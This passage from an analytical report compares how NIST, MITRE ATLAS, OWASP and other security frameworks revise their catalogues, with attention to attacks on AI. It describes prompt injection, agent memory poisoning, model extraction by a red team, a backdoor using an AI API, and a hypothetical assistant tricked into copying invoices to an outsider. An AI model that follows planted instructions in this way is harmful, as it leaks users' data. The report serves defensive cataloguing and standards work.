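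The team's account also modestly supports setting deadlines. OWASP analysed 589 types of weakness for this edition, compared with almost 400 in 2021 and about 30 in 2017. The team said it "had to stop at some point" after spending several months sorting the weaknesses into categories, though the work could have taken several more.

### ISO's five-year reviews

Under its own rules, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) must review every standard it publishes at least once every five years. In this process, called systematic review, its members vote on whether to keep, revise or withdraw the text. According to OECD material on the process, the ballots go out in batches four times a year, and technical specifications, a less formal kind of ISO document, are reviewed at least every three years.

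The rule sets a deadline for reviewing a standard, but the review doesn't have to lead to a change. SecurityWorldMarket's *ISO 9001 gets a quality check* reported that the committee responsible for ISO 9001, the widely used quality management standard, reviewed the 2015 text, found it still useful and left it in place. Users still learned from the review that the committee had checked the text and stood by it.

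ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, can comply with a five-year review rule even though its editions, dated 2005, 2013 and 2022, are eight and nine years apart. A review does not necessarily lead to a new edition.

Certified companies also need time to move to a new edition after it is published. ISO published the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 on 25 October 2022. The International Accreditation Forum, an association of the bodies that supervise certifiers, then set a transition period of 36 months in a document that is mandatory for its members and the certifiers they accredit (IAF, 2023). Certifiers have to change before their clients can. In Ireland, the national accreditation board (INAB) asked certifiers to apply for approval by 30 April 2023. INAB's *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2023) then required them to use the new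 edition for all new and renewed certificates from 30 April 2024 at the latest, and to finish moving existing clients by 31 October 2025.

After that date the old certificates expired. NSAI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Transition Policy*, from Ireland's national standards authority, required every client to pass a transition audit first. (The policy gives the year of the old edition as 2017, because European standards bodies adopted the 2013 text in that year. Someone who relies on the label alone could think the old requirements four years younger than they were.)

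Old requirements can stay in use for the whole interval between revisions plus the transition period. A company could hold a valid certificate against the 2013 text until October 2025, twelve years after ISO published it. This was the normal result of a nine-year interval followed by a three-year transition.

### Retirement dates in PCI DSS

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to businesses that store, process or transmit card data, mostly through their contracts with banks and card companies. The PCI Security Standards Council, which the big card companies founded, published version 4.0 on 31 March 2022. The Council kept the previous version, 3.2.1, valid until 31 March 2024, so for two years businesses could choose either version for their assessments.

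The Council also set separate dates for individual requirements. Version 4.0 added 64, of which 13 applied from the start to any assessment under the new version. The other 51 were best practice until 31 March 2025 and compulsory after that. Most of these needed new technology or procedures, such as automated protection against phishing emails. Unlike the single final date for ISO/IEC 27001, the separate dates let the card industry require the easy changes early without making businesses rush the difficult ones.

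Publishers can change even firm dates. In April 2015 the Council issued version 3.1 outside its then three-year cycle because researchers had shown that SSL, an old method of encrypting web traffic, was no longer safe. It told businesses to stop relying on SSL and early versions of its successor by 30 June 2016. In December 2015 it moved the deadline to 30 June 2018 because many businesses could not replace their systems in time. Faster publishing does little for security when businesses are slow to replace equipment. The out-of-cycle update delivered the warning quickly, but existing systems could keep using a broken method for three more years.

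### Guidance without a calendar

NIST published Special Publication (SP) 800-100, a handbook on information security for managers, in 2006. NIST (2026) released the first draft of a revised version in October 2026 and invited comments until 4 December. The agency says that threats, regulations and its own guidelines have all "changed substantially" since 2006. Changes to the guidelines matter because a handbook that summarises other documents goes out of date whenever one of them changes, even if its own advice was sound. The draft follows the structure of version 2.0 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and refers readers to other publications for technical detail, so it will go out of date in the same way when the framework reaches version 3.0.

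The twenty-year gap is less serious than it sounds, because advice to managers about responsibility, training and planning ages slowly, and NIST revised many of its more technical guides in the meantime. But a manager who picked up the handbook in 2016 could not tell whether NIST had recently checked it and found it sound or had not looked at it. NIST could have made this clear with very little work by publishing a short note of confirmation, like the result of an ISO review.

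NIST's advice on passwords is a more serious case, because the advice itself was wrong. For years organisations made their staff change passwords every few months, and many cited SP 800-63, a guide NIST first published in 2004, as the reason. The guide set a limit on the chance that an attacker would guess a password while it was in use, and changing passwords more often was one way to stay under that limit. This reasoning depends on people choosing a fresh password each time.

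Forced password changes often fail to shut out attackers who already have an old password, the people they are meant to stop. In 2010 Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter of the University of North Carolina tested this on more than 7,700 old university accounts whose owners had been required to change their passwords regularly. Their program took a user's earlier password and tried common changes, such as raising a number by one. With a copy of the scrambled password file to test guesses against, it found about 41% of the later passwords within seconds. For 17% of the accounts it needed fewer than five guesses, few enough to try on an ordinary login page. The study covered only one university.

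In June 2017 NIST reversed the advice to change passwords periodically. The new edition of SP 800-63 said organisations should not require periodic changes but should force a change when there was evidence that someone had stolen the password. In 2025 NIST strengthened "should not" to "shall not".

The dates suggest that the lack of a revision schedule did not cause the delay. NIST published new editions of SP 800-63 in 2011 and 2013, after the North Carolina study, but did not tell organisations to stop in either one. A two-year schedule would have produced roughly the same editions. NIST lacked a step in which somebody checked what evidence supported each recommendation. It also needed the evidence itself, and when it wrote the guide in 2004, researchers had very little data on how people chose passwords.

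The correction also spread slowly to documents that NIST does not control. Version 4.0 of PCI DSS, published almost five years after the reversal, still includes a 90-day password change as one of two options for accounts protected only by a password.

### Rules and dates compared

| Framework | Stated rule | Actual intervals | Time allowed for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATT&CK | Twice a year | 85 to 258 days until 2020; 168 to 191 days since 2021 | None set; most old versions stay online |
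| CWE Top 25 | Yearly | Yearly from 2009 to 2011 and from 2019 to 2025, with an eight-year gap between | None set |
| OWASP web list | Every three to four years | 1 year, then 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4 | None set |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Review within five years | 8 and 9 years | 3 years |
| PCI DSS 4.0 | Three-year cycle at first, later as needed | Almost 4 years after version 3.2.1 | 2 years for the old version, 3 for delayed requirements |
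| NIST SP 800-100 | None | 20 years to the first redraft | Not applicable, as the revision is a draft |
| NIST password advice | None | 13 years to the reversal | None set |

Only publishers with long intervals between revisions set a transition time. This is mostly because catalogues and standards serve different purposes. Nobody loses a certificate when MITRE changes a catalogue entry, so MITRE can publish in October without checking whether users are ready. A standards body that published every six months and allowed three years for each change would have six editions in force at once.

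### What carries over to AI

Some of the older catalogues already cover AI. Version 20 of ATT&CK added techniques that target or use AI, and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. In April 2026 MITRE also added a CWE view (a selection of entries for a particular purpose) on weaknesses in AI products. MITRE created two new categories for the view but no new weaknesses, and took the rest from existing CWE entries. Much of AI security can therefore use existing catalogues and their revision schedules, which saves readers from following another list. Specialised AI taxonomies are still useful because CWE describes mistakes in products and covers less of what attackers do with them.

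The experience with ATT&CK also suggests that a catalogue of AI attacks could appear every six months for years, if its publisher had a steady supply of material and let unfinished entries wait. The supply is the less certain of these two conditions. ATT&CK relies mainly on reports of real intrusions, whereas NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI relies heavily on research papers. A paper can show that an attack is possible long before any criminal uses it, so the editors of an AI catalogue have to decide whether an attack that has only worked in a laboratory deserves an entry. ATT&CK's editors can more often wait to see whether attackers use a technique.

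Ranking by frequency works less well for AI threats. MITRE had 39,080 standardised records for one year's Top 25, and OWASP had results from millions of applications. These counts are meaningful because testers have had decades to agree on what to look for. A new way of hijacking AI agents may have no standard test or agreed name, so a low count is weak evidence that the danger is small. OWASP uses a survey to cover risks that tests can't yet detect. That is a better precedent for AI, although experts in a young field have less experience to base their votes on.

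The long transition periods are the hardest part to justify for AI. If a standards body had issued an AI security standard in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and followed the timetable of ISO/IEC 27001, companies could still hold valid certificates in 2032 against a text that probably would not mention prompt injection. The AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is subject to the same five-year review rule. It is less likely to become outdated than the standard in this example because it mostly covers how an organisation should assess and manage its risks and does not list particular attacks.

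Simply shortening the transition would cause problems, as the SSL deadline showed. Revising a standard more often doesn't enable companies to replace their systems faster. Separate dates for separate requirements, as in PCI DSS, look more promising. A standard for AI agents could require companies to withdraw unnecessary access rights within weeks, which takes little new technology, and allow two years to redesign how agents handle text from outside.

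In October 2026, MITRE tried another way of easing the change by releasing two versions of the CWE catalogue on the same day. Version 5.0 changed the format so much that some software could no longer read it, so version 4.21 carries the new content in the old format as far as that format allows. MITRE had warned users 55 days earlier. This approach would work well for AI catalogues that software reads automatically. It is a poor model for requirements because an old requirement, unlike an old file format, may leave the people who keep using it open to attack.

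The password case is perhaps the closest parallel to AI guidance. In 2004, NIST had to give advice before anyone had good data on how people behaved, and writers of AI guidance are often in that position now. Some recommended defences against prompt injection have been tested only against attacks that were already public, and CAISI's tests showed how misleading such results can be. Reviewers of AI guidance could record the evidence behind each recommendation, and the date of that evidence, so that the next reviewers know which advice to retest first.

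## How NIST and MITRE revise their catalogues of attacks on AI

NIST and MITRE catalogue many of the same attacks on AI, but in different forms. NIST's taxonomy is a report of more than a hundred pages that stays fixed until the next edition. MITRE's ATLAS is a database, so MITRE can add one technique without revising the rest. Since 2023, NIST has taken longer between versions of its report, while MITRE has gone from a few ATLAS releases a year to roughly one a month.

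### The gaps between NIST's editions

NIST's first taxonomy of attacks on AI, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), never got past the draft stage. One author was from NIST and four were from MITRE. NIST took comments on the draft until 30 January 2020, and marked it obsolete on 8 March 2023 because the first draft of a new series, NIST AI 100-2, had replaced it.

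| Version | Date | Days since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| First draft of AI 100-2 | 8 March 2023 | – |
| 2023 edition | 2 January 2024 (approval) | 300 |
| 2025 edition | 24 March 2025 (release) | 447 |
| Draft of the 2026 edition, SP 2400-102 | 9 November 2026 | 595 |

NIST's plan to update the report annually appears on the web page for the 2025 edition, so only one update has come due so far. It was due on 24 March 2026, a year after the 2025 edition, but NIST released the next version 230 days late, as a draft. When NIST announced Vassilev's theorem in June 2026 in support of constantly updated defences, the update to its own list of attacks was already eleven weeks late.

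The final text will take longer still. Comments on the draft close on 18 December 2026, so even if NIST approved it that day, the final editions would be 634 days (about 21 months) apart. NIST took 300 days to turn the first draft into an approved edition. At that speed, the 2026 edition would appear in early September 2027, almost two and a half years after the last one. NIST may well be faster this time because it has two earlier editions to build on, but the material on agents is largely new.

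The labels make the series look more regular than it is. The edition published in January 2024 is officially the 2023 edition, and the next is the 2025 edition. A reader who sees 2023, 2025 and 2026 in a list of references would guess that NIST skipped 2024 and then resumed yearly editions.

### What each edition changed

In the January 2024 edition, Vassilev and colleagues split the subject into predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, and generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. The predictive part took up 29 pages and the generative part 15, which fairly reflected the research at the time, because academics had studied evasion and poisoning for years before chatbots became popular. The edition covered direct and indirect prompt injection, but its attacks had no identifiers, so anyone referring to one had to cite a section or page.

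The 2025 edition kept the predictive part about the same length and expanded the generative part to 21 pages. NIST said it restructured the generative part to keep up with the technology and with how businesses were using it. "Direct prompt injection" became "direct prompting attacks", with separate sections on attack techniques and on extracting information. The contents list no longer included a section on deserialization, in which a model file runs harmful code when a program loads it. New sections covered real-world evasion and poisoning, agent security, and benchmarks for measuring a system's vulnerability.

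The biggest practical addition was the index, which gives identifiers to 23 attacks. The identifiers make later changes more disruptive. In 2024 NIST could rename a section and break only page references, but moving or merging NISTAML.015 now affects every document that cites it.

The 2026 draft changes which attacks NIST covers more than how it classifies them. It focuses on agents and has a second index for attacks on them, but NIST's summary describes the classification in almost the same words as in 2025. NIST has also moved the document to a different series. Vassilev and colleagues say the draft builds on the "historical" AI 100-2 series, so someone who watches only for a new AI 100-2 will miss its successor.

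### Drafting, comments and corrections

The three versions of the report since January 2024 had four, six and five authors, with at most two from NIST each time. The others worked for a university, security companies or the British government's AI Security Institute, and the latest draft has an author from ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices. The authors review the research literature, talk to specialists and draw on their own studies. NIST then publishes a draft and invites comments by email. It may have to release these comments under the Freedom of Information Act. The authors revise the text, and NIST's Editorial Review Board approves it.

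The board approved the 2025 edition on 20 March and NIST released it four days later, so speeding up this final step would hardly reduce the production lag. The comment period is also a small part of the total. NIST allowed at least three months for comments on the 2019 draft and 39 days for the 2026 one. Most of the 595 days between the last two versions therefore presumably went on research and writing, and perhaps on the authors' other jobs.

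It is less clear which text was the draft of the 2025 edition. The acknowledgments in that edition include people who commented on "the draft version", and NIST announced that it had "finalized" the guidelines of January 2024, although its review board had approved those too. The January 2024 text seems to have been both a finished edition and a draft of the next one. This is an efficient way to collect comments, but a company that adopted that text had no obvious reason to treat it as provisional.

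NIST also corrects editions after publication. On 1 April 2025, eight days after releasing the 2025 edition, it replaced the file with one that updated the authors' affiliations and improved the descriptions of figures for people who can't see them. On 3 June, it reported an error on page x and left the correction for "a future update or revision", according to the web page for Vassilev and colleagues. Page x is the first page of the index, the part other documents are most likely to copy. The next public version was the draft of November 2026, 17 months after NIST reported the error.

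NIST could have issued a numbered correction for the index, as MITRE did in January 2026 for the wrong links in its list of software weaknesses. Without one, someone who downloaded the report and never went back to the web page wouldn't know about the error. Leaving the published text alone does ensure that any two people who cite the 2025 edition have read the same words, but NIST had already replaced the file once for smaller matters.

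### ATLAS from 2021 to monthly releases

ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and others, according to CyberDefenders' guide for security analysts, *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* MITRE opened the ATLAS website in June 2021 with 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021). Reusing a structure that analysts already knew saved MITRE a good deal of design work.

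MITRE had no visible schedule for ATLAS in its first four years, although it was releasing ATT&CK every April and October for most of that time. MITRE lists ATLAS updates in 18 months from June 2021 to October 2025. The gaps between updates ranged from one month to seven and averaged three. Some updates were tiny. In October 2021, MITRE added two case studies, one on backdoors in mobile apps and one on fooling antivirus software, and left the number of techniques unchanged.

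| ATLAS release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (2.0.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| October 2021 (2.2.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | 16 | about 101 | about 69 | 57 |

The first three rows come from MITRE's own release notes and the last from CyberDefenders. The number of techniques rose by 36 in the 51 months from June 2021 to September 2025, then by about 35 in the next eight months. About half of this later growth came by November 2025, when version 5.1.0 had 84 techniques, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI.

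The number of tactics in MITRE's AI catalogue has barely changed in five years, while the number of techniques has more than tripled. This supports the view that broad categories outlast the entries below them. It is better evidence than a publisher's expectation because MITRE had plenty of opportunities to change the tactics. But it isn't conclusive, because MITRE took most of the tactics from ATT&CK and has a reason to keep the two catalogues aligned even if a different arrangement would suit AI better.

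*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, May 2026) reported that ATLAS had moved to monthly releases "to deliver faster updates". MITRE seems to have reached roughly this pace earlier. It issued version 5.1.0 in November 2025 and version 5.4.0 in February 2026, which means three more releases in three months if it skipped no version numbers. The May 2026 release is labelled 2026.05, which shows when MITRE published it but, unlike the old three-part numbers, doesn't indicate how much changed.

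MITRE releases ATLAS monthly, and each release is a separate edition that can be cited. MITRE keeps the data in a public repository, where Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, counted 29 tagged versions by the end of March 2026. Each tag marks a fixed copy, so the text of version 5.4.0 will be the same a year later.

The faster pace also depends on who contributes. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group funded by member organisations, started a project called Secure AI in 2024 to strengthen ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 companies for contributing to its latest phase, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several large banks, and credit the project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. The increase in entries is therefore weak evidence that attackers have become several times more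 inventive, because it is at least as much a result of MITRE finding more people to document their methods.

As with ATT&CK, users get a new ATLAS release only when the makers of their tools adopt it. ThreatConnect's *CAL 3.15.4 Release Notes* describe an update from ATLAS 4.9.1 directly to 5.5.0, which has 97 techniques. Despite ATLAS's monthly schedule, customers who relied on ThreatConnect's automatic tagging went without MITRE's additions from September 2025 until some time after February 2026.

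### Labels for the strength of evidence

Since version 5.0.0 MITRE has listed attacks that have worked only in a laboratory and labelled them as such. Each technique in ATLAS has one of three levels of "maturity", which MITRE defines by the evidence for the technique's use:

- *Feasible*: it has worked in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated*: a red team exercise or a demonstration has shown that it works on a realistic AI system.
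- *Realized*: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

One incident that CyberDefenders describes illustrates the middle level. In 2020 Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that allocated cloud computing resources automatically. The team sent the model enough queries to build a working copy, found inputs that the copy handled wrongly, and used them to make the original approve requests it should have refused. The exercise fits CyberDefenders' description of ATLAS case studies as "real attacks on real systems", but it shows only that such an attack is possible, since nobody with bad intentions carried it out.

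MITRE can raise a technique's maturity label from feasible to realized without changing its name or identifier, because the label is separate from the entry. Users can also filter the website by maturity, so a small security team can start with the techniques that criminals are known to have used.

The levels are a sensible starting point but aren't enough on their own. They reflect what people have observed, and attacks on AI are easy to overlook where nobody keeps records of prompts or of what an agent did with its tools. An attack with no known victims may be rare, or it may be common and undetected. The levels also apply to attacks, not defences, so they don't show whether anyone has tested the recommended countermeasure against an attacker who adapts.

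### How a submission becomes an entry

Outsiders can propose techniques, mitigations and case studies, and the Secure AI project built new submission forms to make this easier. The ATLAS website checks each uploaded case study file against a schema, which defines the fields the file must contain and their format. Accepted material goes into the repository as source data. Scripts combine all the data into a single file, automatic tests check it for errors, and the website displays the result.

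The schema check catches a missing date or a badly formed identifier, but it can't detect an invented incident or an old attack under a new name, so somebody still has to read the submission and decide whether it deserves an entry. Automation can speed up the other steps, but a monthly schedule leaves less time for this decision.

The SesameOp case shows how an incident can lead to a new technique in ATLAS. Researchers had described a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer, that received commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants. The attacker's messages looked like ordinary use of AI. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, helped turn the published research into an ATLAS case study (AML.CS0042). The case study led to a general technique, "AI Service API" (AML.T0096), which covers attackers who use such services as part of a longer attack.

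SesameOp also broadens the catalogue's scope, because it is closer to an attack that uses AI than to an attack on AI. The victim could be any computer, and the attacker uses the AI service only to communicate. Including it is defensible, since the defenders who need to recognise the traffic are often the people who look after a company's AI services. But if the catalogue includes such cases, it will grow faster than the list of weaknesses in AI systems.

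The other techniques Zenity contributed to the first ATLAS update of 2026 include "AI Agent Clickbait" (AML.T0100), which covers web pages built to lure an AI browser into clicking a link, copying code or downloading a file. Zenity calls this a new class of attack, and some of the entry's examples are useful additions, such as buttons designed to attract a program that reads the screen. Others, such as hidden instructions in a page's code, fit the older ATLAS entry for indirect prompt injection just as well. Adding entries quickly risks this kind of overlap. Two analysts could easily record the same incident under different identifiers, which is the problem Kiribuchi and colleagues found in NIST's index.

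Zenity has a commercial interest in new entries on agents, since each one helps describe the market for its products. That doesn't make the entries wrong. Companies that monitor agents are the most likely to see new attacks on them, and MITRE could hardly cover the field without their help. But their commercial interest is a reason for MITRE to be strict about overlapping entries, and for readers to check an entry's maturity label before they buy anything.

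### The OpenClaw investigation

MITRE has also published material between ATLAS releases in response to particular events. It investigated OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without constant human supervision, after several security incidents involving the agent. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) announced the results on 9 February.

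The investigators matched the incidents to ATLAS tactics and techniques and diagrammed the order of the steps. From this they identified "chokepoint" techniques, the steps on which attackers rely. If several routes to a company's files all include the same step, such as changing the agent's settings, blocking that step closes all of them. A catalogue's list of techniques can't show this because it doesn't record which steps attackers tend to combine.

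MITRE published the investigation outside its regular release cycle and did not change the catalogue with it. Readers got an analysis of current incidents straight away, and any new techniques could be added later in a numbered release. Cunningham and Dotter write that the Secure AI project helped produce the first ATLAS "Rapid Response Report", which is probably this one, and that the same process will allow quicker investigations after other major events. MITRE has not said how quick these will be, and one report is too few to judge whether the process will last.

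A publisher with monthly releases can add an urgent entry with little delay, so rapid reports would be more useful to one with long intervals between editions, such as NIST. NIST's closest equivalent is CAISI's technical posts, such as the one on agent hijacking from January 2025, but these have no formal connection to the taxonomy. NIST could link them to the relevant identifiers with little effort, so that readers of the 2025 edition have something newer to consult while they wait for the next one.

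### Attacks on agents in the two catalogues

NIST added a separate section on AI agents about six months before MITRE released its main set of agent techniques, but MITRE covered agents in far more detail.

| | NIST's taxonomy | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| First section or set of entries on agents | March 2025 | September 2025 |
| Detail at that point | Less than a page | 15 new entries, 11 of them specifically about agents |
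| Separate identifiers for attacks on agents | Draft of November 2026 | September 2025 |

The January 2024 table of contents lists no section on agents. The 2025 edition has one, "Security of Agents", which takes up less than a page (p. 54). Vassilev and colleagues also discuss harm from agents elsewhere, for example an email assistant that spreads malicious messages, but none of the 23 attacks in the index has "agent" in its name. The closest is NISTAML.039, "Compromising connected resources".

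In September 2025, MITRE added 15 entries on AI agents to ATLAS, 7 techniques and 8 sub-techniques, which came from work with Zenity. (Vectra AI dates the joint update to October and counts 14 techniques.) The new entries include poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration, finding out which tools it has, and stealing data by making it use one of them. In the same release, MITRE renamed an existing entry, "LLM Plugin Compromise", to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". That entry was about the add-ons through which early chatbots could reach other services, so ATLAS already covered the attack before it used the word "agent". At least four more techniques with "agent" in the name followed in early 2026.

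These dates cast doubt on the comparison Cisco published in December 2025, which rated ATLAS as having no coverage of tools or of several agents working together. The rating may be fair for groups of agents, but it was wrong about tools in the version then available. Cisco had probably used an older one. A comparison of catalogues can be out of date on the day it is published, and a monthly revision schedule makes that more likely.

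Suppose in October 2025 an attacker emails a company's AI assistant a hidden instruction to save a false note in its long-term memory. The note tells the assistant to copy every invoice to an outside address, and the assistant does so for weeks. An analyst using ATLAS could record "AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory" for the planted note and "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation" for the copied invoices. Using the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, the analyst could record NISTAML.015 for the indirect prompt injection and NISTAML.039 for the leak. Both NIST labels are accurate, but neither shows that the instruction stayed in memory. The company might then delete the email but leave the note, and the assistant would keep copying invoices.

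The analyst would still have a reason to read the NIST report, because it follows each main class of attack with a discussion of defences and where they fail. MITRE's notes for September 2025 list 15 new ways to attack a system and no new mitigations, and the Secure AI project later added more than four times as many techniques and sub-techniques as mitigations. NIST's discussion of defences takes longer to write than a catalogue entry and probably goes out of date more slowly than the list of attacks, so NIST could update its index every few months and leave the discussion for full editions.

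## How votes and incident records shaped OWASP's 2026 list

OWASP ranks the risks in its Top 10 for LLM Applications, so each edition depends on a judgement about which risks are worst. NIST and MITRE can add an attack to their catalogues without making that judgement. Practitioners alone made it for OWASP's early editions. For the 2026 edition, OWASP also counted incidents, and the risk at the top of the list ranked differently by incident count than by practitioners' judgement.

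### The editions since 2023

OWASP published version 1.0 of the list in August 2023 and version 1.1 that October, according to DeepStrike, a security-testing company. The 2025 edition came out on 18 November 2024, 13 months after version 1.1. The 2026 edition came out on 3 August 2026, more than 20 months after the 2025 edition, although their labels are one year apart.

OWASP doesn't seem to have worked to a published schedule. In April 2026, AI Era's anonymous reference page *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* said there was a community questionnaire for a new edition but that OWASP had announced no timetable.

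The release date is slightly uncertain. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a post on a Taiwanese technology site, recorded that in the days after the release OWASP's download page gave 3 August and the document's cover gave 4 August. A week later, the document's date field had changed to "to be decided". Eric also found that the list's main web page still presented the 2025 edition as the latest. DeepStrike found the 2025 entries there in November, so a reader who relied on that page could have cited the old list three months after OWASP replaced it.

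Respan, a company that sells tests of AI agents, has traced the entries through all three lists:

| 2026 entry | What it covers | 2023 rank | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | Input that makes the model follow an attacker | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | Leaks of private or confidential data | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive Agency | More tools, permissions or independence than the task needs | 8 | 6 | 3 |
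| Supply Chain | Compromised models, data or components from outside | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | Tampering with what the model learns or retrieves | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded Consumption | Running up computing costs, or copying the model | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | Wrong output that people or programs act on | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden Context Exposure | Leaks of instructions and tool descriptions the user can't see | – | 7 | 8 |
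| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in the search layer that fetches text for the model | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper Output Handling | Other software using the model's output without checking it | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Several entries have changed name or scope. In 2025, OWASP renamed Model Denial of Service to Unbounded Consumption and merged Model Theft, tenth in 2023, into it. OWASP dropped Insecure Plugin Design, seventh in 2023, and divided its content between Excessive Agency and Supply Chain.

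OWASP added no categories in 2026. It put instructions hidden in images and audio under Prompt Injection, for example, and insecure code written by AI assistants under Improper Output Handling. According to Respan, OWASP thought thin new categories would fragment the list without improving it.

### How OWASP combined the two kinds of evidence

The vote came first, as in earlier editions, and hundreds of practitioners took part. OWASP (2026) describes the contributors to the edition only as "hundreds of AI security experts" and does not say how many of them build AI systems, defend them or sell products for defending them.

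The project then assembled 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the team built classifiers to process the records and found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The other 1,075, about 14%, were excluded. This could skew the results if the excluded records differ from the detailed ones, as they might if victims of some kinds of attack are less willing or able to explain what happened.

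Finally, OWASP gave the vote three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. If V is a risk's standing in the vote and I its standing in the incident record, both on the same scale, then

score = 0.75 × V + 0.25 × I.

The project leaders gave incident records a low weight because the list is a consensus product, and they did not want one noisy year of data to override that consensus. They expected a weight of one quarter to be enough to move an entry by one tier where votes and incident records differed widely.

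The ranking depends on the scale as well as these weights. OWASP must have used something finer than ranks, such as points, or made a further adjustment, because a weighted average of ranks would have put Sensitive Information Disclosure first. That category ranked about second in both the vote and the incident record, so it would have scored about 2. Prompt injection came first in the vote but no better than eleventh by incidents, so it would have scored at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. On a points scale, prompt injection stays ahead of Sensitive Information Disclosure if its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in the incident record.

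### Where the vote and the incidents disagreed

Prompt injection would not have made the top ten if the list had been ranked by incident counts alone. Invicti wrote in a headline that the top risk "almost didn't make it", but this overstates how close it came to being left off, because incidents had only a quarter of the weight and nobody proposed ranking by them alone.

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection incidents to what it calls a defence effect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the document: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because companies also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive data, and leaks are still near the top of the incident record.

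Labelling may explain part of the gap. Prompt injection is usually a means to some other harm. If hidden text makes an assistant forward a customer's file, the victim sees a leak, and whoever reports the incident may never find the text that caused it. Eric describes a diagram in the 2026 edition that arranges the ten risks in three rings: ways into a system on the outside, things that make an attack worse in the middle, and the resulting harm at the centre. One incident can easily involve all three, so classifying it only by the harm leaves its cause uncounted.

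Low incident counts can't establish that "the defenses are working", although Invicti draws that conclusion from them. The conclusion also fits badly with Wilson's remark to ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. The vote kept prompt injection first despite the low counts, and evidence from outside the incident record justifies that ranking. In the competition that CAISI helped to analyse, attackers hijacked agents built on each of the 13 models at least once.

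Voters put misinformation near the bottom, but it was near the top of the incident record, the widest disagreement on the list. It finished seventh, two places higher than in 2025. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a security flaw and files an urgent ticket, so an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw. If the assistant can also change live systems, a similar mistake could do much more damage.

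In *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the security company Mend.io suggests that voters underrated misinformation because they think about attackers, and many recorded failures have none. That seems right, though voters may also have had a defensible reason, since a security team can restrict an agent's permissions but often has little say over how accurate a model is. Mend.io goes too far in adding that the most expensive failures have no attacker. In the sentence Invicti quotes, OWASP says that this kind of failure "lands more often than the vote assumes", which is about frequency, not cost.

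The votes and incident records agreed on Excessive Agency, which rose from sixth to third. Invicti calls this the biggest climb on the list, but Unbounded Consumption rose further, from tenth to sixth. Mend.io attributes that rise to the voters, who had begun to see the cost of runaway AI use on their invoices.

### What the incident record leaves out

An incident enters a public database only if somebody notices it, recognises AI as part of the cause and decides to report it. A company that finds its assistant has been following instructions in a stranger's emails may prefer to fix the problem quietly. A chatbot's false answer to a customer is harder to keep quiet, because the customer has seen it. This difference alone could make misinformation appear more often than prompt injection in incident records, even if both were equally common.

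Vulnerability databases list software flaws, which researchers often report before any attacker has used them, while harm databases list events that have already affected someone. Adding their entries together mixes potential harm with actual harm, which ATLAS distinguishes with its maturity labels. A raw count also gives an incident that wasted someone's afternoon the same weight as one that deleted a database.

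A model with a backdoor passes routine tests until it encounters the attacker's trigger, so until then nobody has an incident to report. Weaknesses in the search layer can be nearly as hard to notice. An SC Media article produced in partnership with the OWASP project explains that when several customers share a system, one may be able to infer the contents of another's documents even if the login controls work properly. A low incident count for either risk would therefore be weak evidence that it is rare.

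New threats also have few recorded incidents, because there has been little time for any to accumulate. For example, Invicti describes instructions hidden in image or sound files as an increasingly practical attack that most companies have no defence against. OWASP's formula handles new threats better than the one behind MITRE's CWE Top 25, which gives rare weaknesses almost no score. OWASP adds its two components instead of multiplying them, so a risk with no recorded incidents can still get up to three quarters of the maximum score from votes.

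The drawback is that OWASP relies on opinion for new threats, and opinion is the evidence it had hoped to check. Wilson said that 2026 was the first time in three years that the project had enough incident data for it to carry real weight, and that the risks had been purely theoretical when the list began. The risks of each new kind of AI system will probably also be theoretical at first, with incident data coming later. A publisher will always list threats late if it waits for a solid record, so listing them earlier means sometimes including threats that never materialize.

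An entry's place in an incident ranking also depends partly on how broadly its editors define it. If OWASP had made insecure code from AI assistants a separate entry, those incidents would not have counted towards Improper Output Handling. Merging two categories combines their incidents under one entry.

### Who gains from the ranking

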